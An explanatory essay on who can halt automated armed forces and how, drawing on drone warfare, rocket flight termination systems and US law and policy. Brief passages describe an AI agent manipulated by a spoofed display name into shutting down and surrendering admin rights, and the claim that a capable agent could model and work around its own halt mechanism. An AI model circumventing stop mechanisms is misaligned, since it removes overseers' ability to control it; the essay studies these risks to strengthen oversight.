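# Emergency halt and stand-down authority over automated armed forces

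## What it means to stop an automated force

In an automated armed force, machines rather than soldiers carry out most of the action. The force may include armed drones, uncrewed boats, missile batteries and the software that assigns their targets. Like any other force, it sometimes has to stop, for example when a commander learns that the building ahead is a hospital, a government signs a truce, or the machines begin attacking unintended targets. A stop order is any order that ends or suspends the use of force by machines. It works only if somebody has the authority to give it, it can reach the machines, and the machines carry it out.

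On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US headquarters for automated forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants it to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across all the services, under a four-star commander. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the country's twelfth combatant command, which would put it on the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, and its memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, though the memo adds that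 the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly, keep adapting them and win on cost. It does not mention who may stand them down, though this may only be because mission statements are short.

### Three degrees of supervision

People can supervise an armed machine more or less closely. Under the closest supervision, the machine may find and track a target, but a human must approve each attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but a human can intervene and end the engagement. Under the loosest arrangement, the machine selects and attacks targets and no human can intervene. Military writers often call these arrangements a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

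Which one applies is partly a matter of choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who only supervises, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator who still makes the final decision on every target. Changing the settings and procedures could presumably take that decision away from the operator again.

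The power to approve an attack is separate from the power to call it off. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security, each drone could adjust its flight and carry on after losing the pilot's radio signal. After a lost link (the loss of the connection between a machine and those who command it), no human could have changed the choice of target. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, in Directive 3000.09, depends on who selects the target. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it counts a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous whether or not an operator can override it, so the classification does not show whether a human can stop the weapon.

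Even where an override exists, the person holding it may fail to use it when it is needed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gathers research finding that human overseers defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Their attention also fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them, so an operator who has watched two hundred correct engagements is poorly placed to notice an error in the next one.

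Weapons that nobody can call back have long existed. The anti-personnel mine is one, as the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). A machine that flies to a place and chooses there what to hit is new. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage of drones of this type that they carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a site, where it picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these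 were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The investigators belong to one side of the war, and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, although reporters photographed the computers inside two similar ones.

Ukraine seems to have done something comparable earlier. Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that his country sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. Human pilots then flew other drones over the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. This rests on his account alone. If both reports are right, people have already died in attacks in which no human chose the final target, and at Zaporizhzhia no stop order could have reached the drone after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026),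 in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators of that drone had selected a category of target rather than a specific victim.

### Six things people call stopping

The smallest stop is an abort, which cancels one engagement under way and leaves the rest of the force fighting. Holding fire is broader. The machines stay where they are and keep watching, and may even track targets, but they start no new attacks. They can resume attacking within seconds, which is useful to their commander but does little to reassure the other side. Withdrawal moves the machines away. This takes fuel and time, and some machines may not have enough fuel left to get home. A stand-down takes a whole force out of action until someone orders it back.

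Switching a machine off and destroying it differ from other ways of stopping it because they act on the machine itself and not only on its use of force. Switching off is often not the safest option. A parked ground vehicle is harmless without power, but a quadcopter that loses power falls, with its warhead, onto whatever is underneath. The safe state, meaning the condition in which a stopped machine does least harm, therefore depends on the machine and the moment. Industrial engineers met this problem long ago, and Perez cites machinery standards that distinguish cutting the power at once from cutting it after a controlled halt. Destruction is useful because it is final, but that also means nobody can undo a mistake.

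An abort and a stand-down also put different demands on the equipment. An abort has to be fast, because every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop it. A stand-down can usually take longer but has to be complete. If each of a thousand drones has a 99 per cent chance of receiving the order, on average ten will go on fighting, which may be enough to wreck a truce.

### One stop from start to finish

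Just Security describes a case that shows how many things have to go right to stop an automated force. A brigade launches a drone swarm at enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Suppose we add that they have driven in among occupied houses, and that the brigade would not have approved the attack had it known.

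Before anyone can stop an automated force, a person or a program has to detect that it should be stopped. The crew of a reconnaissance drone, a nearby infantryman, or software that compares the scene with the original orders could do this, but will often lack the authority to order a halt. Perez finds the same gap in American chemical plants, where federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" while the worker closest to the danger has only a right to refuse the work. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one.

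Someone with the authority to stop the force must then decide to do so, and a clear rule doesn't guarantee that they will. Airline pilots are able and required to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but Perez reports that they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases.

The order now needs authentication, a check that it comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered or replayed it. Without this check, anybody can stop the force. Perez recounts a case in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. But authentication takes time and equipment, and it will sometimes reject the real commander.

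To stop an automated force, the time needed to notice a problem, decide to halt, authenticate the order, transmit it and react must total less than the time left before the point of no return. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 1.7 kilometres for every minute a commander spends deciding. Drones may receive the order and fail to comply. Those that comply must still reach a safe state, perhaps by climbing and circling or by landing in a field and disarming their warheads, and someone should confirm that they have done so.

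Last, someone has to permit a restart, a step planners tend to forget. Perez surveyed forty mostly civilian instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping and that none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. In a war, the pressure to restart begins at once because the enemy has not stopped, so a halt has little effect if any officer can restart the force on a hunch.

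### Missed stops and false stops

A stop can go wrong in two ways. In a missed stop, the force needed to halt but did so too late or not at all. In a false stop, the force halts without good cause, because of an error, a fault or hostile action.

People may fail to use an emergency stop when it is needed, or use it when it is not, and both problems arise even with escalators. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez relates that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee halted the machine. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once kept its stop buttons unpublicised for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled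 them. Making a button conspicuous encourages both rescue and misuse. Boston ran a campaign after the death, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the expectation that publicity leads people to act sooner.

Because the commander has imperfect evidence, reducing the risk of a missed stop increases the risk of a false one. Let *p* be the probability, given what the commander knows, that the force needs stopping, *M* the harm of a missed stop and *F* the harm of a false one. Letting the force continue has an expected harm of *pM*, and stopping it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Stopping is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed stop would be nine times as harmful as a false one, the commander should stop the force whenever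 the chance that it needs stopping is above 10 per cent. Nine in ten of the stops ordered right at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. Raising the threshold would prevent some unnecessary stops, but the commander would also miss some real emergencies.

Better sensors and better authentication can reduce both false stops and failures to stop. With the same evidence, a commander can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, and the harm each would do keeps changing in war. A false stop does little harm during a quiet patrol but may lead to the loss of the whole force during an enemy attack. An enemy who knows what triggers a stop therefore has a strong incentive to cause one.

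### What goes missing with the soldiers

Human armies have always had unofficial ways of stopping that do not require a working radio or a correct code. A soldier who sees a child in a window may hesitate before anyone gives an order. A crew can refuse a command it thinks criminal. A surrounded unit can surrender without permission from above. A rumour of a truce can slow the fighting at the front before the official message arrives.

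A machine holds back or stops only if a designer foresaw the need. Engineers can program a drone to break off when its confidence in a target falls too low, but the drone will not respond to a fact that its designers never thought to include. Rumours can lead soldiers to stop, and this is even harder to reproduce in a machine, because a well-protected one rejects unverified messages. Soldiers' judgements also differ somewhat, so a few in a force of ten thousand may balk at an order that the rest obey, whereas ten thousand drones with the same software will all make the same judgement.

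Human restraint has never been dependable, as the passers-by at the Boston escalator showed. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept up his war on a Philippine island until 1974. He had lost his link to command and could not authenticate the leaflets announcing peace, which he took for enemy forgeries. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. But soldiers brought some restraint with them without anyone having to design it, and whoever replaces them has to build a substitute deliberately.

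### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of what a stop requires, and he asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine. What can be stopped, at what point, and with what side effects? Who may stop it, and over whose objection? What evidence justifies a stop? And does the knowledge of anyone present count in judging that evidence, or only that of experts?

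He applies the questions to a dispute from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The technical means of stopping clearly existed, but the parties disagreed about whether a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards was reason enough to stop, and about who should have the final say on safety. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block that method.

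Perez also distinguishes four kinds of stop, each with its own typical machine.

| Kind of stop | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The whole machine, at once and fairly safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Sequenced (chemical plant) | The process, in stages, since an abrupt halt is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds fixed in advance | Certified experts and officials |
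| Networked (railway) | One train, with effects on all the others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Rulebook signals for each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
| Distributed (AI agents) | Parts of the system, while other parts may run on | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the company's own judgement, which the system itself may corrupt | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

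AI agents also differ from the other three in that a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it, whereas a train resists stopping only through its momentum.

An automated force can present all of these problems within a few hours. One drone on a good radio link is nearly as simple to stop as an escalator, except that its owner must keep the stop button out of reach of passers-by and the enemy. A missile battery intercepting an attack resembles the chemical plant, because halting it abruptly may let the attack through. A swarm resembles the railway, because if some of its members stop, the rest may collide with them or lose their cover. Software that directs the whole force from several computers at once resembles the AI agents.

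Perez also examined some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI, which two language models coded independently. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle depended on the type of harm. For harms such as deepfakes and fraud, it was mostly legal, because somebody could have intervened but no one had clear authority to do so. For physical harms, and for systems that act by themselves, it was mostly technical. The incidents are only a rough guide to war, because they come from civilian life, where there is usually no enemy trying to jam or forge the order. Still, the drones at Zaporizhzhia fit the second pattern, since they had no antenna to receive a recall order, whoever had the authority to give it.

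## Flight termination systems in rocket testing

A flight termination system destroys or disables a rocket that leaves its safe path. New rockets often fail, and people under a stray one would have no time to get out of the way. The main US test ranges therefore share a long set of rules for these systems, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). Sweden's Esrange Space Center follows the same standard with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*. Unlike the drones at Zaporizhzhia, which had no way of receiving a stop order, a test rocket probably has as thoroughly engineered a stop as any machine.

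### From the map to the explosive charge

Before launch, safety staff map the places that need protection and calculate where wreckage would land if the flight ended at any given moment, allowing for the wind. They then draw limits that the rocket must not cross. These limits have to lie well short of the protected places because stopping a flight takes time. The Range Commanders Council counts delays in the tracking data, the ground displays, the safety officer's reaction, the transmitters and the equipment on board. If these add up to three seconds, and the point where the wreckage would land is moving across the map at two kilometres a second, the limit must be at least six kilometres short of a protected town, plus a margin for scattered debris. Longer delays require tighter limits, which will end some flights that would have done no harm.

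Tracking equipment follows the rocket, and the rocket's transmitters report its condition. A range safety officer watches this information and decides whether to end the flight. This officer has final responsibility for both the decision and the action, according to *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025). The officer belongs to the range, not to the launch team. Range staff operate the consoles during the countdown, the launch team may not activate the termination system without their approval, and the range cannot transfer its safety responsibilities to its customer. The separation makes sense because the launch team has reason to hope that an off-course rocket will recover. When Firefly's Alpha rocket failed in September 2021, the Space Force unit that runs the range ended the flight about two minutes after lift-off, according to Space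 Launch Delta 30's *Firefly Alpha Terminated Mid-Flight*.

The termination order travels by radio, traditionally as a combination of tones labelled A to D. Tones A and C together arm the system. The receiver terminates the flight when B replaces C, but only if it has already been armed. Because a failing rocket may tumble, the signal must arrive with about sixteen times the power the receiver needs across 95 per cent of the directions around the vehicle. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and its effect.

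A rocket normally carries two receivers, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. Engineers mount them well apart and, where they can, facing different ways, so that one blow does not break both. The termination system must also keep working if any other system on the rocket fails, including the guidance computer, whose failure may have caused the emergency.

Where a range uses a fail-safe, loss of signal can also end a flight. The ground transmits a steady signal, and a receiver that loses it for longer than a set time terminates the flight automatically. Engineers can connect the two receivers so that the fail-safe acts only when both have lost the signal, while a direct termination command needs only one working receiver. If one receiver then stops picking up signals, the other can still carry out a command, and the fault alone does not end the flight.

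How the system ends a flight depends on the vehicle. A charge may split the casing of a solid-fuel motor, or rupture the tanks of a liquid-fuel rocket so that the propellant disperses. The charge must not detonate the propellant. If the range can accept the rocket hitting the ground in one piece, closing the fuel valves may be enough. For a pilotless aircraft, the system can move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide. The action must always be irrevocable. The system stays armed until the rocket reaches orbit or can no longer reach a protected area. An automatic device may disarm it only after at least two separate conditions, such as time and altitude, confirm this.

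### Why ranges began to encrypt the command

Requiring a sequence of tones prevents random noise from triggering a flight termination system, but it does not identify the sender. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large unmanned US reconnaissance aircraft, was flying normally on a test from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it received commands to arm and destruct. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) reports that the commands came from a test range that had no part in the flight, and FlightGlobal reports that they came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The rules required staff to coordinate frequencies only within their own training area, and the two bases were in different areas. The manufacturer's programme manager told FlightGlobal's Norris that somebody more than 250 kilometres away had been testing a termination signal and that the Global Hawk was high enough to pick it up. The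 $45 million aircraft crashed inside a restricted area and hurt nobody.

A second false stop occurred in November 2001. A Strategic Target System missile's termination system fired 55 seconds into the flight, while controllers in Alaska were handing the missile over from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) describes the missile as under control and within all limits until then.

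These two accidents, along with letters from NASA's inspector general urging better communications security, led the ranges to develop an encrypted system. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes the new system, which replaces the tones with a digital message that the ground station encrypts using Triple DES, a standard cipher. The receiver acts only on a message from someone with the right key, so it would have ignored the Nellis signal. Extra data in the message lets the receiver correct errors caused by interference. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) reports an early trial in which a team used the system to terminate an air-to-air missile.

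Encryption might not have saved the missile in Alaska, because a receiver will accept a wrong command as genuine if a legitimate transmitter sends it during a handover. The change was also slow: the ranges began their study in April 2000, and production equipment first flew on an aircraft in July 2010.

### Why nobody proves the reliability by trial

The Range Commanders Council requires a termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. The system should fail no more than once in a thousand uses, and a worse system must have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing the same evidence. An older federal rule for commercial launches set the same figure (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

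The Federal Aviation Administration now bases how reliable a flight termination system must be on the danger to the public. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), a company that relies on ending a flight to keep the public safe needs a "highly reliable" system, under section 450.145 of the launch rules, if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas outside the company's control. If the average is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough.

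Suppose engineers tried to demonstrate 0.999 by trials alone. If each use succeeds with probability *R*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. The engineers need enough trials that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would get through all of them no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

Testers would have to run 2,995 trials without a failure, and one failure would raise the number to about 4,740. No rocket programme can afford this, since each full trial of a destruct charge destroys a rocket. Real test records are far shorter. By March 2011, Tow's encrypted system had been through about 80 ground and flight operations without failing. That is a good start, but a system that failed once in every 27 uses would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of the same record.

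The 0.999 figure is a prediction, not a measurement. The Range Commanders Council treats the requirement as met if the system follows the design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system works in preflight checks.

The predicted reliability depends heavily on redundancy. If one receiver and its wiring fail 3 per cent of the time, two independent sets will both fail only 0.09 per cent of the time (0.03 × 0.03), which is just inside the limit. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both sets at once, such as a shared software error, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.23 per cent, and the system no longer qualifies. This is why the standard requires separate batteries and mountings.

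The component tests are deliberately harsher than flight. Qualification units must survive shocks at twice the highest expected level, and three times as many heating and cooling cycles as the flight units undergo in their own tests. The results apply only to the tested design. A manufacturer that moves its factory or stops production for more than three years must requalify the component. Nobody may change an approved system or substitute a part without the range's permission.

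The older federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also limited false stops. The chance that the ground equipment would send an unwanted command during a flight had to be below one in ten million, much stricter than the one in a thousand allowed for a failure to stop. But this limit covered only stray commands and did not prevent an officer with bad information from deliberately sending a real one.

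### Termination without a radio link

A radio command needs a clear line of sight to the vehicle. Agte and colleagues put the usual limit of ground-based links at 40 to 60 kilometres, beyond which a range needs relay aircraft, ships or satellites. When an order is relayed through a geostationary satellite, the signal's travel time alone is about 240 milliseconds, almost all of the 250 milliseconds that most ranges allow. Ground stations are also expensive and vulnerable to weather, and animals have dug and chewed near the radars.

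In an autonomous flight termination system, a computer on the rocket applies the rules for ending a flight. Before launch, safety staff convert the limits on their map into a data file and sign it electronically so that the computer can detect any change. During the flight, the computer works out its position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure the rocket's own movements. It repeatedly compares this position with the limits and fires the termination equipment if the rocket crosses one. It must also end the flight if the rocket behaves erratically or starts to break up. People still write the rules and set the limits, but the system can end a flight without anyone watching.

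The range standard requires at least two independent tracking sources, none of which may drop out for more than three seconds. Independent reviewers must check the software, which must not contain hidden features or backdoors. Even then, an autonomous system may replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. NASA first flew test hardware for an autonomous system in April 2006, on a small research rocket. According to Agte and colleagues, the technology is now standard on NASA and Space Force launches, but the other armed services have not yet adopted it for their missile tests.

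The designers also have to choose what the computer does when it develops a fault. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed rockets are designed to favour destruction, and many unrecoverable software errors are each enough to destroy the vehicle. The equipment on a crewed rocket can be much the same, but a false stop would do more harm. A crewed rocket must therefore be able to suffer any one fault without being destroyed, and the system may have to delay firing the charge until the crew has escaped. NASA's *Safety Considerations when Repurposing Commercially Available Flight Termination Systems* (2023) warns that commercial units built for uncrewed rockets lack the protection against accidental firing that crewed flights need.

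### Electron, Starship and Ariane 5

On 25 May 2017 the American company Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment briefly lost contact with the rocket, and safety officials followed their procedures and ended the flight, although nothing was wrong with the rocket. According to the company's account in SpaceNews, a contractor had misconfigured equipment that received data from the rocket, while other data, some from Rocket Lab's own receivers, showed the Electron on course. Clark (2017), in *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year*, traces the premature command to a programming error in ground equipment. The onboard system shut down the engines but did not blow up the rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket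 Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

Rocket Lab had an interest in showing that its rocket was sound, but its account fits the sequence of events. The officials decided reasonably, because an officer cannot know that a rocket is safe without seeing it. Everything between the order and the engines worked. The fault lay in the information the officials had, so a more reliable receiver or a better code would not have helped.

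When SpaceX's Starship lost control in April 2023, its autonomous system issued a destruct command and, by SpaceX's account, fired all the detonators as expected. The rocket broke up only after what the company called an "unexpected delay", which its chief executive, Elon Musk, put at about 40 seconds. Aerospace America reports that Musk saw a need for a much longer detonating cord and thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped to break up the vehicle. Neither he nor the company has made entirely clear whether the charges had any effect.

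Forty seconds is 160 times the delay that most ranges accept. The computer detected the emergency and the explosives went off, so checking those components alone would have suggested that the stop had worked. The mistake was assuming that the charge would be enough to break up this particular rocket. Testing whether a stop works requires checking the state of the machine afterwards, as well as whether it received the order.

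The third case was flight VA241, a European Ariane 5 launched from French Guiana on 25 January 2018. An independent commission of inquiry found that the rocket's inertial units had a starting direction of 90 degrees instead of the 70 this mission needed. The rocket headed about 20 degrees too far south from its first seconds, and a tracking station in Brazil never picked up its signal. Nobody terminated the flight. The rocket released its two satellites into the wrong orbit, and they later used their own fuel to reach their intended orbits.

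It is hard to say whether the flight should have been terminated. The rocket was plainly off course, but the duty to terminate depends on the danger to people on the ground. Nobody was hurt and the customers kept their satellites, though that does not prove that letting it fly was the right decision. The cause also matters for autonomous systems. The rocket's guidance system registered a normal flight, and a safety computer that relied on the same inertial units would presumably have found nothing wrong either. The American rule about two independent tracking sources guards against this problem.

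### What carries over to armed forces

The rules for pilotless aircraft on test ranges are the closest to what an armed drone would need. An aircraft with an autopilot must have a termination link separate from the link its operators use to fly it. The termination link takes priority over the flying link. The aircraft may also carry a fail-safe that acts only when both links are lost. An armed force could copy most of these rules. It could also separate the people who monitor safety from those whose mission depends on continuing, as ranges do.

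Onboard limits are also attractive, because they work without a radio. A drone with no antenna could still carry a map of places it must not enter, and turn back or disarm itself at the boundary. A range's limits, however, cover only where the vehicle is and how it is flying. They would have kept a drone out of a city marked in advance, but could not have detected that the tanks it was sent to attack had just driven in among occupied houses.

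The cleared ground under a test flight is harder to reproduce for armed drones. Range staff can let a broken rocket fall because they have moved people out of the way and know roughly where the pieces will land. An armed drone may be over a street when the order comes, so its safe state may be a flight back to an empty field. That requires working navigation and enough battery, so stopping a drone depends on more of its systems than stopping a rocket does. Range staff also know the rocket's intended path, so a large departure from it is good evidence of a fault. An odd turn is weaker evidence when a drone is searching for vehicles, because it has no single correct path and may have turned toward a vehicle it found.

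An armed force is also harder to stop because it may have many vehicles operating at once, while a range usually has one in the air. If each of a thousand drones had a stop with a reliability of 0.999, and failures were independent, the chance that all of them stopped would be only 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require each stop to fail no more than about once in 19,500 uses, and proving this by trial would take about 58,000 successes in a row.

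On the other hand, an army could run a few thousand trials, because small drones are cheap and a stop that ends in a landing destroys nothing. But the drones will keep changing. The Autonomous Warfare Command must continually adapt its weapons, whereas a test range allows no change to a termination system without approval. An army that updates its drones every few weeks would need either a way to retest the stop just as often or stopping equipment that is sealed off from everything it updates.

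Trials on a quiet range are also weak evidence about war, because they test for ordinary faults, such as a bad connector or a flat battery, and not for deliberate interference by an enemy. A range can destroy any rocket that loses its signal because nobody there is trying to jam the signal. If a whole force followed the same rule, an enemy could destroy it with a jammer. Armed forces fit termination equipment to missiles for testing but do not necessarily want it in combat, and nuclear missiles in service have no destruct link.

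The biggest difference between rocket testing and war may be the consequences of a false stop. On a test range, a false stop loses a rocket and some data, while a missed stop could kill people in a town, so the threshold for stopping should be very low. The officials who ended the Electron flight lost a sound rocket, but I don't think the rule they followed was a bad one. In war, a false stop may leave soldiers without the drones that were protecting them. This is more like stopping a rocket with a crew on board, so an army borrowing from rocketry should probably start with NASA's rules for crewed flights, which require that no single fault can destroy the vehicle.

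## What law and military policy require

Test ranges have a long standard that sets out the equipment and permitted delay for ending a flight, and which officer is in charge of doing so. No equally complete standard exists for weapons in war. The law of war requires certain attacks to be called off, and American policy requires certain controls on autonomous weapons, but neither gives anyone the specific job of stopping a whole force.

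### The duty to call off an attack

Under article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, holds that customary law imposes a similar duty on every state, and that each side in a conflict must do everything feasible to fulfil it.

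A brigade's drone swarm may arrive after the enemy tanks have driven in among occupied houses. Once someone in the brigade learns this, article 57 requires the brigade to abort the attack if the expected harm to the residents has become excessive. This duty applies to particular attacks, so it would not by itself require the brigade to be able to stand down all its drones for a truce.

The preceding paragraph of the treaty applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the treaty does not specify who has the duty to cancel one. Lawyers usually read that duty as binding anyone who can halt the attack, including the crew carrying it out. When a computer replaces the crew, the duty falls to people further away, who may have no way to halt the attack.

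People disagree about whether the article therefore forbids a weapon that nobody can communicate with after launch. One side argues that the facts can change until the moment of impact, and that the duty would mean little if an army could escape it by removing the weapon's antenna. The same article also requires constant care to spare civilians and feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. The other side points to the words "becomes apparent", which suggest that the duty begins only when somebody learns of a reason to stop the attack. For generations, armies have also fired shells that they could not recall, and hardly anybody thinks this made the shells unlawful.

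The comparison with shells is less apt for a drone that searches for an hour before picking its target. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, roughly where the gunner aimed it. With the drone, the facts have far more time to change, and its commander knows less at launch about what it will hit. The article probably doesn't require a live link to every weapon, but a commander who gives up the link has to make up for it beforehand, for example by choosing a short flight, a small search area and a place without civilians. The precautions required depend on what is feasible, and a commander whose enemy jams every radio can honestly say that a live link wasn't feasible.

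### Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific about equipment. The Department of Defense sets it out in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds the department's own staff. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, so manual control is not required.

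The most concrete rule on stopping requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive sets no maximum period or area. A weapon with an onboard clock and map could meet this rule without a radio.

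Operators must also have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", along with feedback on what the system is doing. The rule does not require these procedures to work after launch, so a switch that works only before launch might satisfy it.

For weapons that use AI, the directive adds five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. The "Governable" principle requires the department to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Because this covers deployed systems, a drone without an antenna would have difficulty meeting this requirement, unless the ability to shut itself off counts. The principle applies only to unintended behaviour, so it would not cover a drone that attacks a trench at one o'clock, as its operator programmed it to, after two governments signed a truce at noon.

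The directive's strongest wording is in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to meet this definition. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. An operator-supervised weapon can skip these reviews if it attacks only equipment, not people, and either defends a base or crewed ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack or protects drones and other uncrewed vehicles already on operations. A weapon with no human override can still pass the reviews, whose checklist repeats the rule on time and area but does not require a live override.

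The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it rules out the reading that a weapon should avoid all risk by never attacking. It therefore allows for some failures to stop, because a weapon that stops too readily is useless. It does not specify what level is acceptable, whereas a test range has its figure of 0.999, so others must decide.

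The directive's requirements for software changes are looser than the range rules. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to show that it has not degraded "critical safety features". Before fielding the weapon, the department must also demonstrate that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover software that recommends targets to a whole force, even though stopping that software might be the quickest way to stop the force.

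The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The design rules still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to verify that the designers followed them. Under the defense act for fiscal 2026, the department must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not report again if a waiver runs past its expected end.

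The directive covers operators in detail but names no one above them who may order a general stop. It makes the heads of combatant commands responsible for using these weapons as designed and tested. They can presumably order their own subordinates to cease fire, as commanders always could. But the directive does not require a channel for sending such an order to every machine at once, or specify who decides whether to stop machines that serve several commands.

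### The order to rewrite it

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum's stated aims include faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

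The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this requirement goes further than the 2023 directive. The pilots who reportedly counted hits by Ukraine's autonomous quadcopters could observe the outcome but apparently could not correct it. However, the definition is vague, since corrective action might mean recalling a drone in flight or fixing its software the following week. The memorandum separately requires protection against suppliers who could disable military AI.

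The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. It may have issued one without releasing it, in which case the defence committees should know, because the fiscal 2024 defence act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

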